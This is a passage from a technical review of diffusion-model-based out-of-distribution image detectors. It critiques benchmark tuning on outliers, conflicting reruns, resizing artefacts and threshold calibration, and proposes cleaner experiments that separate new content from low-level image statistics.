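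A slightly different rule for choosing timesteps could have given much worse results. Barkley and colleagues combined each of five early timesteps with each of five later ones. The 25 averages range from 0.776 to 0.897, with a mean of 0.842, though the paper describes them as consistently high. All five combinations that include timestep 100 score 0.780 or lower.

With timesteps 1 and 300, SCOPED's sign factor lowers AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.863 to 0.468. Barkley and colleagues keep the factor because it raises the mean over the 25 combinations from 0.810 to 0.842, and they conclude that vision tasks need it. This comparison uses outliers, so outlier data influenced the choice of statistic even if it did not influence the choice of noise levels.

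### Outliers in the validation set

Shoushtari and colleagues tuned EigenScore on outliers openly. For validation they sampled 500 inliers and 500 outliers, and they tested on separate images. Keeping the images separate prevents the detector from memorising individual outliers, but the settings still reflect what kind of outlier is coming. The chosen settings differ from task to task:

- CIFAR-10 against SVHN uses only timestep 150.
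- CIFAR-10 against CelebA uses only timestep 100.
- CIFAR-100 against CelebA uses timesteps 450 and 500.
- SVHN against CIFAR-100 uses ten timesteps, from 100 to 550.

EigenScore's way of combining repeated noise draws was also chosen separately for each task. More than 60% of the gain in its average from this tuning comes from the CIFAR-100 against CelebA task. Training the network requires no labels or outliers, but the headline figure is for a detector whose users already have examples of what they want to detect.

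Tuning on outliers predates diffusion-based detectors. Mahmood and colleagues note that ODIN, which detects outliers from a classifier's confidence, was tuned on 1,000 held-out images from each outlier set. Their comparison of MSMA with ODIN therefore put MSMA at a disadvantage.

Barkley and colleagues similarly claim that DiffPath sweeps hyperparameters on outlier benchmarks. In their appendix, Heng and colleagues report trying several numbers of mixture components, such as 50 and 100, and several types of covariance matrix for DiffPath-6D. They don't say which data or criterion they used to choose among them. Using the likelihood of held-out inliers would be legitimate, but using AUROC on the benchmark would not. The appendix therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim for the mixture model.

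DiffPath's other settings are easier to judge because Heng and colleagues publish the comparisons. They varied the base dataset, the number of steps and the set of statistics, and measured each variant on the outlier tasks. The recommended detector has the best average in every comparison. Using five or ten steps hardly matters, but using six statistics instead of one raises the average by 11 points with the CelebA model. Heng and colleagues also had a reason for using six statistics that didn't depend on the benchmark, the case of photographic negatives.

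Goodier and Campbell provide a milder example. They tested CCLR with five thresholds $k$ and used its best result on each pair of datasets when comparing it with other methods. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this selection added at most 1.7 points.

### Selection rules that use only inliers

*GEPC* gives an explicit procedure for choosing timesteps. At each candidate timestep, it computes the statistic for every inlier, then divides the standard deviation by the absolute value of the mean to get the coefficient of variation. It keeps the timesteps with the smallest coefficients, two by default, and weights each in inverse proportion to its coefficient.

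The idea is that a statistic that barely varies among inliers will make any deviation stand out. But a statistic can also be stable because it ignores the input. Take 1,000 fine directions in the Gaussian example, with inlier variance 0.01, and measure the squared length of the noise prediction for a randomly noised image. Its coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{2/1000}$, or 4.5%, at every noise level. Its power to detect a smooth outlier with variance 0.001 is very different from level to level:

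| Noise variance | Coefficient of variation | Outlier's mean, relative to the inliers' | Gap in inlier standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 4.5% | 72% lower | 16 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.9% lower | 0.2 |

The criterion rates the two noise levels as equally good. Javid and colleagues, who adopted the same principle for DUO, guard against this by considering only low to intermediate noise levels, because heavy noise obscures the structure of the individual input. The choice of noise level therefore depends heavily on this restriction, which comes from general knowledge of diffusion models rather than from the stability measure.

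Javid and colleagues choose the network layer using stand-ins for outliers, which they make by rotating inlier images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees or flipping them upside down. They look for the layer that responds most usefully to the change. This uses no images from the benchmark's outlier sets, but it relies on a guess about what outliers are like. A rotated photograph keeps all its pixel values and almost all its fine texture, so the test favours layers that respond to layout. It gives no direct evidence about a layer's sensitivity to blur or grain, and it works poorly for inliers that look much the same after rotation, such as a dotted surface or the digit 0.

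Another option is to use every timestep. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found on ImageNet that features from the whole diffusion trajectory did better than those from its first half, its second half or the best single timestep. The task was to distinguish kinds of shift, partly using labels, and a model that learns from labels can ignore useless features in a way that an unsupervised sum cannot. When Shoushtari and colleagues increased the number of timesteps in EigenScore from five to seven and then ten, its average AUROC fell from 0.834 to 0.823 and 0.808, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.778 to 0.627.

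### One method, one task, several results

Published figures for the same method on CIFAR-10 against SVHN differ by far more than the gaps between competing methods.

| Method | Reported by | AUROC | Known differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | Heng and colleagues | 0.091 | Released CIFAR-10 network and its standard likelihood code |
| Likelihood bound | Goodier and Campbell | 0.941 | Own network, absolute errors, different weights |
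| Likelihood bound | Li and colleagues | 0.046 | Network trained on CIFAR-10 |
| Likelihood bound | Shoushtari and colleagues | 0.545 | Own networks of the EDM design |
| MSMA | Mahmood and colleagues | 0.991 | Nearest neighbours as the second-stage model |
| MSMA | Heng and colleagues | 0.957 | Rerun based on the official code |
| MSMA | Li and colleagues | 0.611 | Network trained on CIFAR-10 |

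The 0.941 probably comes from the reversed decision direction that Goodier and Campbell's loss curves suggest. Without the reversal it would be 0.059, and three of the four likelihood figures would lie between 0.046 and 0.091, which is good agreement for different networks.

The 0.545 is harder to explain. Shoushtari and colleagues used the same public likelihood code as Heng and colleagues, but their networks have a different design, and they do not describe how they combined the two. Their correction for image complexity, which subtracts the length of a compressed file, also had surprisingly little effect. It changed the AUROC from 0.545 to 0.540, while such a correction changed it from 0.091 to 0.921 in the experiments of Heng and colleagues. One possible cause is that the likelihood score and the file length were on such different scales that the subtraction made almost no difference.

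For MSMA, the difference between 0.991 and 0.957 is probably due to the second-stage model. Mahmood and colleagues got 0.955 with a Gaussian mixture, close to the rerun's 0.957. Heng and colleagues do not name the second-stage model they used, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

The 0.611 appears to come from a version of MSMA without its second stage. If a detector gives each image the same novelty score whichever dataset is the inlier set, its AUROCs for A against B and B against A must add up to 1, because the second compares the same pairs of images in reverse. The MSMA figures that Li and colleagues report add up to 0.985 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the sums for other pairs are also near 1. Refitting a second-stage model to each inlier set would normally break this pattern. It does in the original results, where 0.991 and 0.976 add up to 1.967.

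Refitting for each task should not matter for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, because the network had already trained on the inliers. A second set of results, from networks trained on SVHN, points to the same conclusion. With SVHN as the inlier set, MSMA scores 0.123 against CIFAR-10, while Mahmood and colleagues reported 0.976 for the same pair. A density fitted to the norms of SVHN images would be unlikely to rank most CIFAR-10 images as more familiar than SVHN's own test images, but a one-sided rule pointing the wrong way easily could. Only the code could confirm which was used, but the 0.611 is weak evidence against MSMA as Mahmood and colleagues designed it.

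The DiffPath figures in Li and colleagues' table, by contrast, match those of Heng and colleagues to three decimal places in all twelve tasks. So the table compares DiffPath's published results with much weaker results from reruns of its competitors.

Reported results for DDPM-OOD differ widely even between papers that say they used its official repository. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Heng and colleagues report 0.390 and Shoushtari and colleagues report 0.944. DDPM-OOD is among the weakest diffusion-based methods in the first comparison and the runner-up in the second. The two papers used different networks, and neither gives enough detail to explain the rest of the gap. A lead of two or three points in a table of reruns is therefore weak evidence that one statistic is better than another.

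### Setting a threshold for abstention

In practice, a detector often decides when a system should abstain, which means declining to act on an input or passing it to a person. A threshold at a quantile of the inliers' novelty scores needs no outliers, and a small adjustment makes it exact for finite samples. Sort the novelty scores of $n$ held-out inliers from low to high and use the one at position

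$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate one is willing to accept. If a new inlier comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the $n+1$ gaps that the sorted scores create. With $n=100$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 96th score. Five of the 101 gaps lie above it, so the probability of a false alarm is 4.95%.

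That probability is an average over possible calibration samples. The long-run rate for any one sample can be higher or lower, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points for 100 held-out inliers and 0.7 for 1,000.

The guarantee holds for any statistic, including a useless one. A detector that assigns random novelty scores also flags 5% of inliers, along with 5% of outliers. The threshold does not control how many outliers the detector misses, because that depends on the outliers. In the brain-scan experiment, the detector classified far more scans of six-year-olds than of one-year-olds as familiar at the same threshold.

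The threshold also does not control what fraction of alarms are correct. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is an outlier and that the detector catches 90% of outliers with a 5% false-alarm rate. Among 100,000 inputs, it raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

The 5% is also an average over all inliers. If one rare kind of image makes up 5% of them, a detector can flag every image of that kind and no other inliers, and still meet its target. If the inliers change, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner, the guarantee doesn't hold until someone recalibrates the detector.

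Detectors that combine several measurements need a threshold for the combined score. SCOPED takes the larger of two negative log densities, one for each timestep. Separate 5% thresholds for the two could produce false alarms on up to 10% of inliers, whereas a threshold at the 95th percentile of the larger value among inliers keeps the rate at 5%. Taking the maximum still has a weakness, because a negative log density depends on the scale of the statistic. If the ratios at one timestep are spread twice as widely, their negative log densities rise by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and that timestep has more influence on the maximum, although no image has become more unusual. Replacing each value by its rank among the inliers would put both timesteps on the same scale.

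Li and colleagues want a single threshold that works for every inlier set, so they subtract the mean of the reference inliers' novelty scores and divide by their standard deviation. Inlier scores then have a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.86 for CIFAR-10, and −0.12 and 1.06 for SVHN. If these scores were Gaussian, a common threshold of 1.645, meant to give 5% false alarms, would give 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and 4.8% on SVHN. Real novelty scores often have a longer upper tail than a Gaussian, and the mean and standard deviation do not determine how many inliers lie in that tail. Setting the threshold at a quantile of the inlier scores accounts for the tail directly, but requires enough inliers to estimate the quantile.

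## New content or new low-level statistics

An image has semantic novelty if it shows new content, such as a kind of object or scene absent from the inliers. It has low-level novelty if its blur, contrast, colour, texture or compression differs from theirs, whatever the image shows. For a detector fitted to CIFAR-10, which includes frogs but not flowers, a photograph of a sunflower has semantic novelty, while a blurred photograph of a frog has only low-level novelty.

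New content and new low-level statistics can both matter. A hospital may want an alarm when a scanner drifts out of focus, even if its patients are the same. But a high AUROC for separating animals and vehicles from faces does not show that a detector responds to the faces themselves. CelebA's faces are centred, come from larger photographs and share a narrow range of colours, and any of these differences could produce the same AUROC. They are plausible causes because score norms behave roughly like energies in frequency bands, and the early terms of the likelihood bound depend heavily on image complexity.

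### The resizing test

Heng and colleagues measured how much one low-level difference, blur from resizing, can contribute to detection. Their ImageNet model takes images of 64 by 64 pixels. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN images are half that width and must be enlarged, while CelebA and Textures images are larger and must be shrunk. Enlarging blurs an image because it fills in new pixels by interpolation, while shrinking does not blur it. Resizing every dataset directly to 64 by 64 therefore lets a detector tell many pairs of datasets apart by blur.

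To fix this, they first shrink the larger images to 32 by 32 and then enlarge both sets. The table shows DiffPath-6D's AUROC with each procedure.

| Inliers against outliers | Resized separately | Resized equally |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 against Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| SVHN against Textures | 1.000 | 0.969 |
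| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| CelebA against Textures | 0.981 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-100 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| Average | 0.942 | 0.850 |

In the first seven rows, separate resizing enlarges only one of the two sets. With equal resizing, the average over those rows falls from 0.999 to 0.844, and the result on CIFAR-10 against CelebA falls from apparently perfect to no better than chance. The error would also have changed the ranking of methods, since 0.942 is almost level with MSMA's 0.945, the best average among the diffusion-based detectors in the same paper.

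Blur from upsampling is easy to detect because it leaves almost no variation along most directions in image space. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 values. If interpolation computes them all from 3,072 original values, at least 9,216 directions contain only rounding error. A natural photograph has some variation in most of those directions, so a statistic that measures energy at fine scales can separate the two kinds of image without information about their content.

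Equal resizing removes the largest artefact but probably not all of them. The faces have still been shrunk one more time than the CIFAR-10 images, and the datasets may also differ in compression and camera quality. The corrected values are better estimates of how well DiffPath detects new content, but they may still be too high.

### Perfect scores on ordinary photographs

MSMA's best results may also reflect low-level statistics rather than new content. Mahmood and colleagues took their outliers from the public collection released with ODIN, which contains scenes from LSUN and iSUN and everyday objects from TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the inlier set and a Gaussian mixture as the second stage, MSMA had an AUROC of 1.000 on all of these sets and on images of pure random noise, and no outliers passed at the 95% threshold.

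Differences in content do not explain this order well. The same detector scored only 0.955 on SVHN, which consists entirely of house numbers, while TinyImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, as CIFAR-10 does. A person would find the house numbers far easier to separate from CIFAR-10 than a small photograph of a dog.

In the paper that introduced the detector CSI, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found that faulty image operations had added artificial noise to the resized LSUN and ImageNet images in this collection. They released corrected versions. A method that measures fine-scale energy would easily detect such noise.

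But resizing cannot be the whole explanation, because MSMA also scored 1.000 on the cropped versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet. Crops keep the original pixels, so they have no interpolation artefacts. Cropping does change the scale, which alone can alter the amount of fine detail. A 32 by 32 pixel crop of a larger photograph may show only a piece of wall or fur, whereas a CIFAR-10 image fits a whole animal into the same space. Running MSMA on the corrected images would show how much of the perfect score depends on faulty resizing.

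### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

Pairing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 avoids most of these problems, since both sets contain photographs of the same size and style. Most detectors do badly on this pair. Heng and colleagues report scores of 0.615 for MSMA and 0.590 for the better version of DiffPath. Javid and colleagues tested more methods and also used TinyImageNet as the outlier set.

| Method | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet |
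|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.570 | 0.457 |
| LMD | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.592 | 0.558 |
| GEPC | 0.582 | 0.427 | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| DiffPath | 0.554 | 0.475 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| EigenScore | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.899 | 0.755 |
| DUO | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.952 | 0.855 |

They also report 0.553 for SCOPED and 0.535 for DiffPathV2, a related detector from another 2025 paper, *Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models*, by Abdi and colleagues. With CIFAR-100 as the inlier set, SCOPED scored 0.446 and DiffPathV2 scored 0.483.

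EigenScore and DUO are clearly better than the rest on the first pair. Shoushtari and colleagues report 0.884 for EigenScore, or 0.869 with the same timesteps for every task, so tuning on outliers accounts for little of the result. DUO's result comes almost entirely from its sensitivity readout, which scores 0.861 alone, while its reconstruction error scores 0.601.

As with the MSMA reruns, the AUROCs for the two directions must add up to 1 if a detector's score does not depend on which set is familiar. The totals for EigenScore and DUO are 1.52 and 1.53, so their values depend strongly on the training data. The totals for DiffPath, GEPC and SCOPED are between 1.00 and 1.03. Their second-stage models could raise the total above 1, but they have little effect on it for this pair.

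Both successful methods do much worse when CIFAR-100 is the inlier set, partly because it includes buses, pickup trucks, foxes and wolves, so a model trained on it has been trained on images that resemble CIFAR-10's trucks and dogs. Better settings may not help much. When Javid and colleagues used some CelebA outliers to select DUO's layer and noise levels, its AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.898 with CIFAR-10 as the inlier set and CIFAR-100 as the outlier set, but fell from 0.657 to 0.645 with the sets swapped.

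CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 may differ in some fine-scale property as well as in content. The SCOPED paper reports an AUROC of 0.863 on this pair without the method's sign factor, using a diffusion model trained only on faces. Such a model is unlikely to have learned the difference between a truck and a tree. The evidence is weak, because the sign factor lowered the AUROC to 0.468 and the later rerun gave 0.553. Still, an AUROC of 0.88 on this pair doesn't prove that a detector responds to content.

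### One outlier set, two very different results

DiffPath's results on TinyImageNet look like another resizing effect. Its AUROC is 0.993 when the outliers come from TinyImageNet and 0.554 when they come from CIFAR-100, although both sets contain a wide range of everyday things. DDPM-OOD and LMD, which compare an image with a restored version of it, do no better on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-100.

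Heng and colleagues also tested DiffPath with CIFAR-10 as the inlier set and TinyImageNet among the outliers. They report only an average AUROC of 0.607 over CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The same ImageNet model scored 0.580 on CIFAR-100, so its AUROC on TinyImageNet must have been about 0.63. The other paper reports 0.993 for the same method on the same pair of datasets.

They used different diffusion models, which may explain some of the gap. But Shoushtari and colleagues, who first reported the 0.993, also resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels, which shrinks the 64-pixel-wide TinyImageNet outliers and leaves the CIFAR-10 images unchanged. Heng and colleagues' rule for equal resizing would then enlarge both sets, weakening any trace of the shrinking at the finest scale. Such a trace is therefore a plausible cause of the near-perfect result, but only a test of both procedures on one model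 could confirm it. The high TinyImageNet scores of EigenScore and DUO need the same check.

Results on larger images show a similar contrast. Javid and colleagues used photographs of human faces at 256 by 256 pixels as the inliers. DiffPath scored 0.998 against microscope images but only 0.593 against animal faces, and EigenScore scored 0.899 and 0.532. Microscope images differ from portraits in almost every low-level respect, while animal portraits share the layout and photographic style of human ones. Despite its success on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, EigenScore does poorly at separating human faces from animal faces. DUO scored 0.999 on both tests, which is better evidence that it responds to content, although it could instead be detecting the distinctive texture of fur.

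### DiffPath compared with classifier-based detectors

Heng and colleagues compared DiffPath with four detectors from the standard benchmark OpenOOD, all of which use a classifier trained on labelled inliers. In the first task, CIFAR-10 is the inlier set and CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are the outlier sets. In the second, TinyImageNet is the inlier set and the outlier sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, two collections of similar-looking but unfamiliar categories.

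| Method | CIFAR-10 inliers | TinyImageNet inliers |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.907 | 0.816 |
| VIM | 0.887 | 0.787 |
| KLM | 0.792 | 0.808 |
| DICE | 0.783 | 0.818 |
| DiffPath-6D | 0.607 | 0.845 |

DiffPath is the worst of the five on the first task, by almost 18 points, and the best on the second. Heng and colleagues suggest that classifiers do better on near-OOD tasks because training with labels teaches them the fine features that distinguish one class from another. A generative model learns the whole distribution, and its training does not particularly emphasise those features.

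That explanation fits the first column but not the second. One difference is that the diffusion model was trained on ImageNet, which contains the categories of the second inlier set. Another is that NINCO's images come from several other sources, so they may differ from the inliers in both processing and content. SSB-hard comes from the larger ImageNet collection, so it is the better test for new categories. But the published figure is an average over both outlier sets, so it is unclear whether DiffPath detected new categories or new sources.

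### Which noise levels carry content

The available evidence suggests that new content shows up mainly at lower noise levels, although one might expect it to show up mainly at high noise, which leaves only the broad layout of an image.

Javid and colleagues varied the single noise level at which DUO measures sensitivity, keeping everything else fixed. With CIFAR-10 as the inlier set, CIFAR-100 was easiest to detect at around timesteps 25 to 50 of 1,000, and detection got worse at higher noise levels. On their schedule, the noise at those timesteps has a standard deviation of about 12 to 22 grey levels out of 255, and a person can still recognise most objects through it.

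EigenScore works best at somewhat higher noise levels. Shoushtari and colleagues chose timesteps 100, 150 and 200 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Using ten timesteps instead of five lowered the AUROC on this pair from 0.869 to 0.819, and in the reverse direction from 0.635 to 0.578. They also found that each of the three leading eigenvalues became less informative as the noise grew. But none of their published settings uses a timestep below 100, so the best noise level for EigenScore could be lower.

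A plausible explanation is that the network must use an image's content to restore its finer parts. An ear or a wheel is still visible under moderate noise, and what the network has learned about ears and wheels affects how it fills in the missing detail. Under heavy noise, only a central blob on a background remains, which is common to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Texture is also strongest at moderate noise, so results there don't measure content alone. Trees and flowers, for example, differ from cars in texture as well as in kind.

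The choice of layer may matter as much as the noise level. In Javid and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-100 as the inlier set, the middle layers of the decoder were best at detecting both near and distant outliers, and the output layer was much worse. Middle layers combine information from wide areas of the image, while the output layer produces a value for every pixel. But these results do not show that the middle layers ignore colour and texture.

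### What DiffPath's odd powers record

DiffPath-6D adds sums of first and third powers to the squares that make up speed and path curvature. The first powers come close to measuring brightness. Suppose that the base dataset is Gaussian with mean zero, and that making every pixel brighter by the same amount is one of its independent directions of variation, with variance $v$. For an image with $d$ pixel values and mean value $m$, the components of the noise prediction then add up to

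$$\sum_i \epsilon_i=\frac{d\,\gamma\,m}{\sqrt{v\,(v+\gamma^2)}} .$$

Everything on the right except $m$ is the same for all images, so the sum measures only the image's mean brightness. The first-power sum of the differences $\dot\epsilon_t$ adds no information in this example because, with equal time steps, it reduces to the last sum minus the first, and both are multiples of $m$.

Colour has less influence than brightness. Suppose the noise prediction at one pixel is $b+a$ in red, $b$ in green and $b-a$ in blue, where $a$ represents a shift from blue towards red. The first powers add up to $3b$, so the colour shift disappears. The third powers give

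$$(b+a)^3+b^3+(b-a)^3=3b^3+6a^2b .$$

The colour shift now matters, but only in combination with brightness, and equal shifts towards blue and red have the same effect. The third powers mainly measure asymmetry, such as whether the strongest deviations from the model's predictions are light or dark.

The AUROC of 0.994 that Heng and colleagues found for photographic negatives fits this account, but mean brightness alone can hardly explain it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average CIFAR-10 pixel is about 0.47 and the average pixel of a negative is about 0.53, and individual photographs vary by much more than this difference. The third powers probably account for most of the result. A negative keeps the same objects and outlines, so the test shows sensitivity to new low-level statistics but doesn't measure sensitivity to new content.

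The benchmark results are consistent with this. With the CelebA model, switching from the one-dimensional to the six-dimensional version raises AUROC by 23.5 points on CIFAR-10 against Textures but by only 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Some of the gain may come from other differences between the two versions. A fairer test would match the brightness, contrast and colour distributions of the two image sets, then compare the detector with and without the odd powers.

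### Scores learned on an encoder's features

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) describes another approach, a detector called ReSCOPED that works like SCOPED but on features instead of pixels. ReSCOPED first passes each input through a frozen pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image or a text into a list of features. It then applies a small diffusion model, with about 8 million parameters, trained on the features of the inlier set.

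Training takes two minutes on one graphics card. Checking a test input takes one pass through the encoder, one through the diffusion model and one derivative calculation. If a system already runs the encoder for its main task, the extra computation is small. With Qwen3-4B, a language model whose features have 2,560 dimensions, detection adds 5.4 milliseconds.

On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the harder direction, ReSCOPED reaches an AUROC of 0.943 with the large version of DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels. DUO scored 0.657 on the same pair. Resizing is unlikely to explain the difference, since both sets have the same original size and Barkley and colleagues resized them equally, following Heng and colleagues. Barkley and colleagues chose one noise level by testing on SVHN against CelebA and used it for every task, so they did not tune it on either CIFAR set.

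The sensitivity to content may come from the encoder rather than the diffusion model, and Barkley and colleagues' own comparison supports this. They tested a much simpler detector on the same features, the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the unlabelled inliers. Across 59 combinations of encoder and task in vision and language, the better detector depended on the dataset when the encoder was weak. With frozen BERT, an older language model, ReSCOPED was better at detecting unfamiliar user requests, while Mahalanobis distance was better at detecting text from unfamiliar sources. As encoders improved, both detectors became more accurate and the gap between them became negligible.

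This means that the score adds little once the features are good. Barkley and colleagues similarly conclude that the choice of detector matters less as encoders grow. Järve and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since their diffusion model reached 0.869 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with features from a classifier. It may not matter to a user which component is responsible for the performance, but the result is more informative about encoders than about what diffusion scores detect.

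The DINOv3 encoder learned from a vast collection of images that almost certainly included the kinds of animal and vehicle in CIFAR-10. The outliers are therefore unfamiliar only to the detector, and the 0.943 result does not show how the method would handle content that the encoder has never seen either.

A detector that uses features can also miss low-level novelty. Encoders of the DINO family learn to give similar features to versions of an image that differ in crop, colour and blur. This helps them represent content, but it should make them less sensitive to a camera that has gone out of focus. Detecting both kinds of novelty may therefore require a detector on pixels as well as one on features.

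### A wider objection to the task

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the most common detectors do not measure whether an input comes from the familiar distribution. They mainly criticise detectors built on classifiers trained on the inliers. Some of these flag inputs with uncertain predictions, but an ordinary inlier can be ambiguous. Others flag inputs that are far from the inliers in feature space, but the features only need to separate the known classes. A classifier for cats and dogs may be confident about an aeroplane that shares a feature with one of them. They argue that larger models and more data do not remove the mismatch, and that generative models also have fundamental limits.

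A modified form of the argument applies to diffusion-based detectors. DiffPath's second-stage model measures whether an image's six statistics are typical of inliers, and many unfamiliar images can have typical statistics. EigenScore measures uncertainty about the clean image, which can be high for a difficult inlier and low for a blank outlier. For both, a good AUROC shows that the measured quantity happened to differ between two particular datasets.

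Barkley and colleagues' detectors improve with larger encoders, but this need not contradict the claim about scale. DINOv3 is not a classifier trained only on the inlier classes, so its training encourages it to represent many features that such a classifier could ignore. Their results show that better features make more kinds of outlier stand out, but not that distance in feature space is the same thing as membership of the familiar distribution.

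### A test that would separate the two kinds of novelty

A cleaner experiment would vary content and processing independently. One could randomly split the classes of CIFAR-100 into two halves, train a diffusion model on one half, and test it on held-out photographs from both. All the images would then come from the same collection and need no resizing. Blurring some of the test images would change their low-level statistics by a known amount.

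The table shows how two idealised detectors would perform if the inlier set contained only sharp images of the familiar classes. Each AUROC is the probability that an image from the second group gets a higher novelty score than one from the first.

| First group | Second group | Detector of content only | Detector of blur only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar classes, sharp | New classes, sharp | High | 0.5 |
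| Familiar classes, sharp | Familiar classes, blurred | 0.5 | High |
| Familiar classes, blurred | New classes, sharp | High | Low |

The third comparison is the most informative because both groups are unfamiliar and the detector has to rank them. Real detectors will fall somewhere in between. Gradually increasing the blur would show where the AUROC drops to 0.5, the point at which blur raises the novelty score as much as a new class does. The same procedure would work for contrast, colour or compression.

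Random halves of the classes can still differ in colour and texture, for instance if one contains most of the sea animals. Training a second model on the other half, with the familiar and new classes swapped, would help control for this. For a one-sided detector, any part of the result that depends only on the images would cancel when the two AUROCs are added, so any excess over 1 would measure the effect of familiarity. Repeating the experiment with several random divisions would show how much the result depends on which classes are new.

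Texture is harder to control because it often comes with the object. One option is to replace the Fourier amplitudes of every test image, familiar or new, with those of a randomly chosen photograph from the familiar classes. The amplitudes measure how much energy an image has at each frequency. Each image would keep its own phases, which largely determine where edges and outlines fall. The second-stage model would need refitting on inliers altered in the same way. If the data were Gaussian and had the same statistics at every position, the length of the score would depend only on the amplitudes, and a detector based on it would perform exactly at chance (0.5). Any better performance from a real detector would have to come from the spatial arrangement of the image. However, the swap makes images look unnatural and could also weaken a detector that responds to content.

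## One unconditional model for many inlier sets

MSMA, EigenScore and DUO use a diffusion model trained on the inlier set, so changing the inlier set requires training a new model. Heng and colleagues avoided this retraining by using one network for every task.

All inlier sets share one diffusion network, but each has its own second-stage model. If $s(x)$ is the network's statistic for an image $x$ and $h_A$ is the density fitted to that statistic over the inlier set $A$, the novelty score is $-\log h_A(s(x))$. Changing the inlier set from $A$ to $B$ replaces $h_A$ with $h_B$ and leaves $s$ unchanged. The network therefore acts as a feature extractor, like the frozen encoder in ReSCOPED, rather than as a density model of the inliers. If it was trained on faces and the inliers are house numbers, the score it estimates points towards images that are more probable as faces. Detection can still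 work as long as inliers and outliers get different values of $s$.

How different the values are sets a ceiling that no second-stage model can exceed. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the statistic's distributions on inliers and on outliers, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of values. At any threshold, the share of outliers flagged exceeds the share of inliers flagged by at most $\delta$, which implies

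$$\text{AUROC}\le\tfrac12+\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2 .$$

With $\delta=0.5$, for example, the limit is 0.875. Only a different network or a different statistic can raise it.

### What refitting the second stage can fix

With a fixed network, a one-sided rule that works when one of two image sets is familiar will fail when the other is. It ranks the images the same way in both cases, so its two AUROCs add up to 1. In the MSMA reruns, the sums were close to 1.

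A second-stage model that measures distance from the inliers avoids this limit only if the two sets have different typical values. The table shows two Gaussian examples.

| Distribution of the statistic | What counts as novel | A against B | B against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres 4 apart, both with standard deviation 1 | High values | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Centres 4 apart, both with standard deviation 1 | Distance from the inliers' centre | 0.995 | 0.995 |
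| Same centre, standard deviations 1 for A and 3 for B | High values | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Same centre, standard deviations 1 for A and 3 for B | Distance from the inliers' centre | 0.795 | 0.205 |

The distance rule works in both directions when the centres differ, but when they coincide, the images of $A$ fall in the middle of $B$'s range and look like its most ordinary members. A user with only $B$ to fit cannot correct this, because $B$ contains no evidence that its most typical values are suspicious.

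### The base-dataset test

Heng and colleagues ran DiffPath-6D with networks trained on four base datasets and with an untrained network. Training on CelebA gave the highest average AUROC, by almost eight points. Faces appear in six of the twelve tasks, as inliers in four and as outliers in two, so the table gives separate averages for the tasks with and without faces.

| Base dataset | Six tasks with CelebA | Six tasks without CelebA | All twelve tasks |
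|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.979 | 0.883 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.818 | 0.888 | 0.853 |
| ImageNet | 0.844 | 0.857 | 0.850 |
| SVHN | 0.814 | 0.861 | 0.838 |
| None (untrained) | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.501 |

On tasks without faces, the CelebA network is slightly worse than the CIFAR-10 network and less than three points better than the ImageNet one. Heng and colleagues also note that the CelebA network's advantage comes mainly from tasks with faces. For an inlier set unrelated to the base dataset, the ImageNet network's 0.850 is probably a better guide to performance than the headline 0.931.

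About 40% of the CelebA network's lead over the ImageNet network comes from one task, in which CIFAR-10 images are the inliers and CelebA faces are the outliers. The CelebA network scores 0.897 on this task, while the other three trained networks score between 0.482 and 0.502. But the CelebA network had trained on the images it was supposed to find unfamiliar, and a user who does not know what the outliers will be cannot choose training data this way.

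Adding the AUROCs for the two directions of each pair helps explain the result. The sum would be 2 for a perfect detector and 1 for a detector whose ranking doesn't depend on the inlier set.

| Base dataset | CIFAR-10 and SVHN | CIFAR-10 and CelebA | SVHN and CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1.849 | 1.895 | 1.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.900 | 1.203 | 1.958 |
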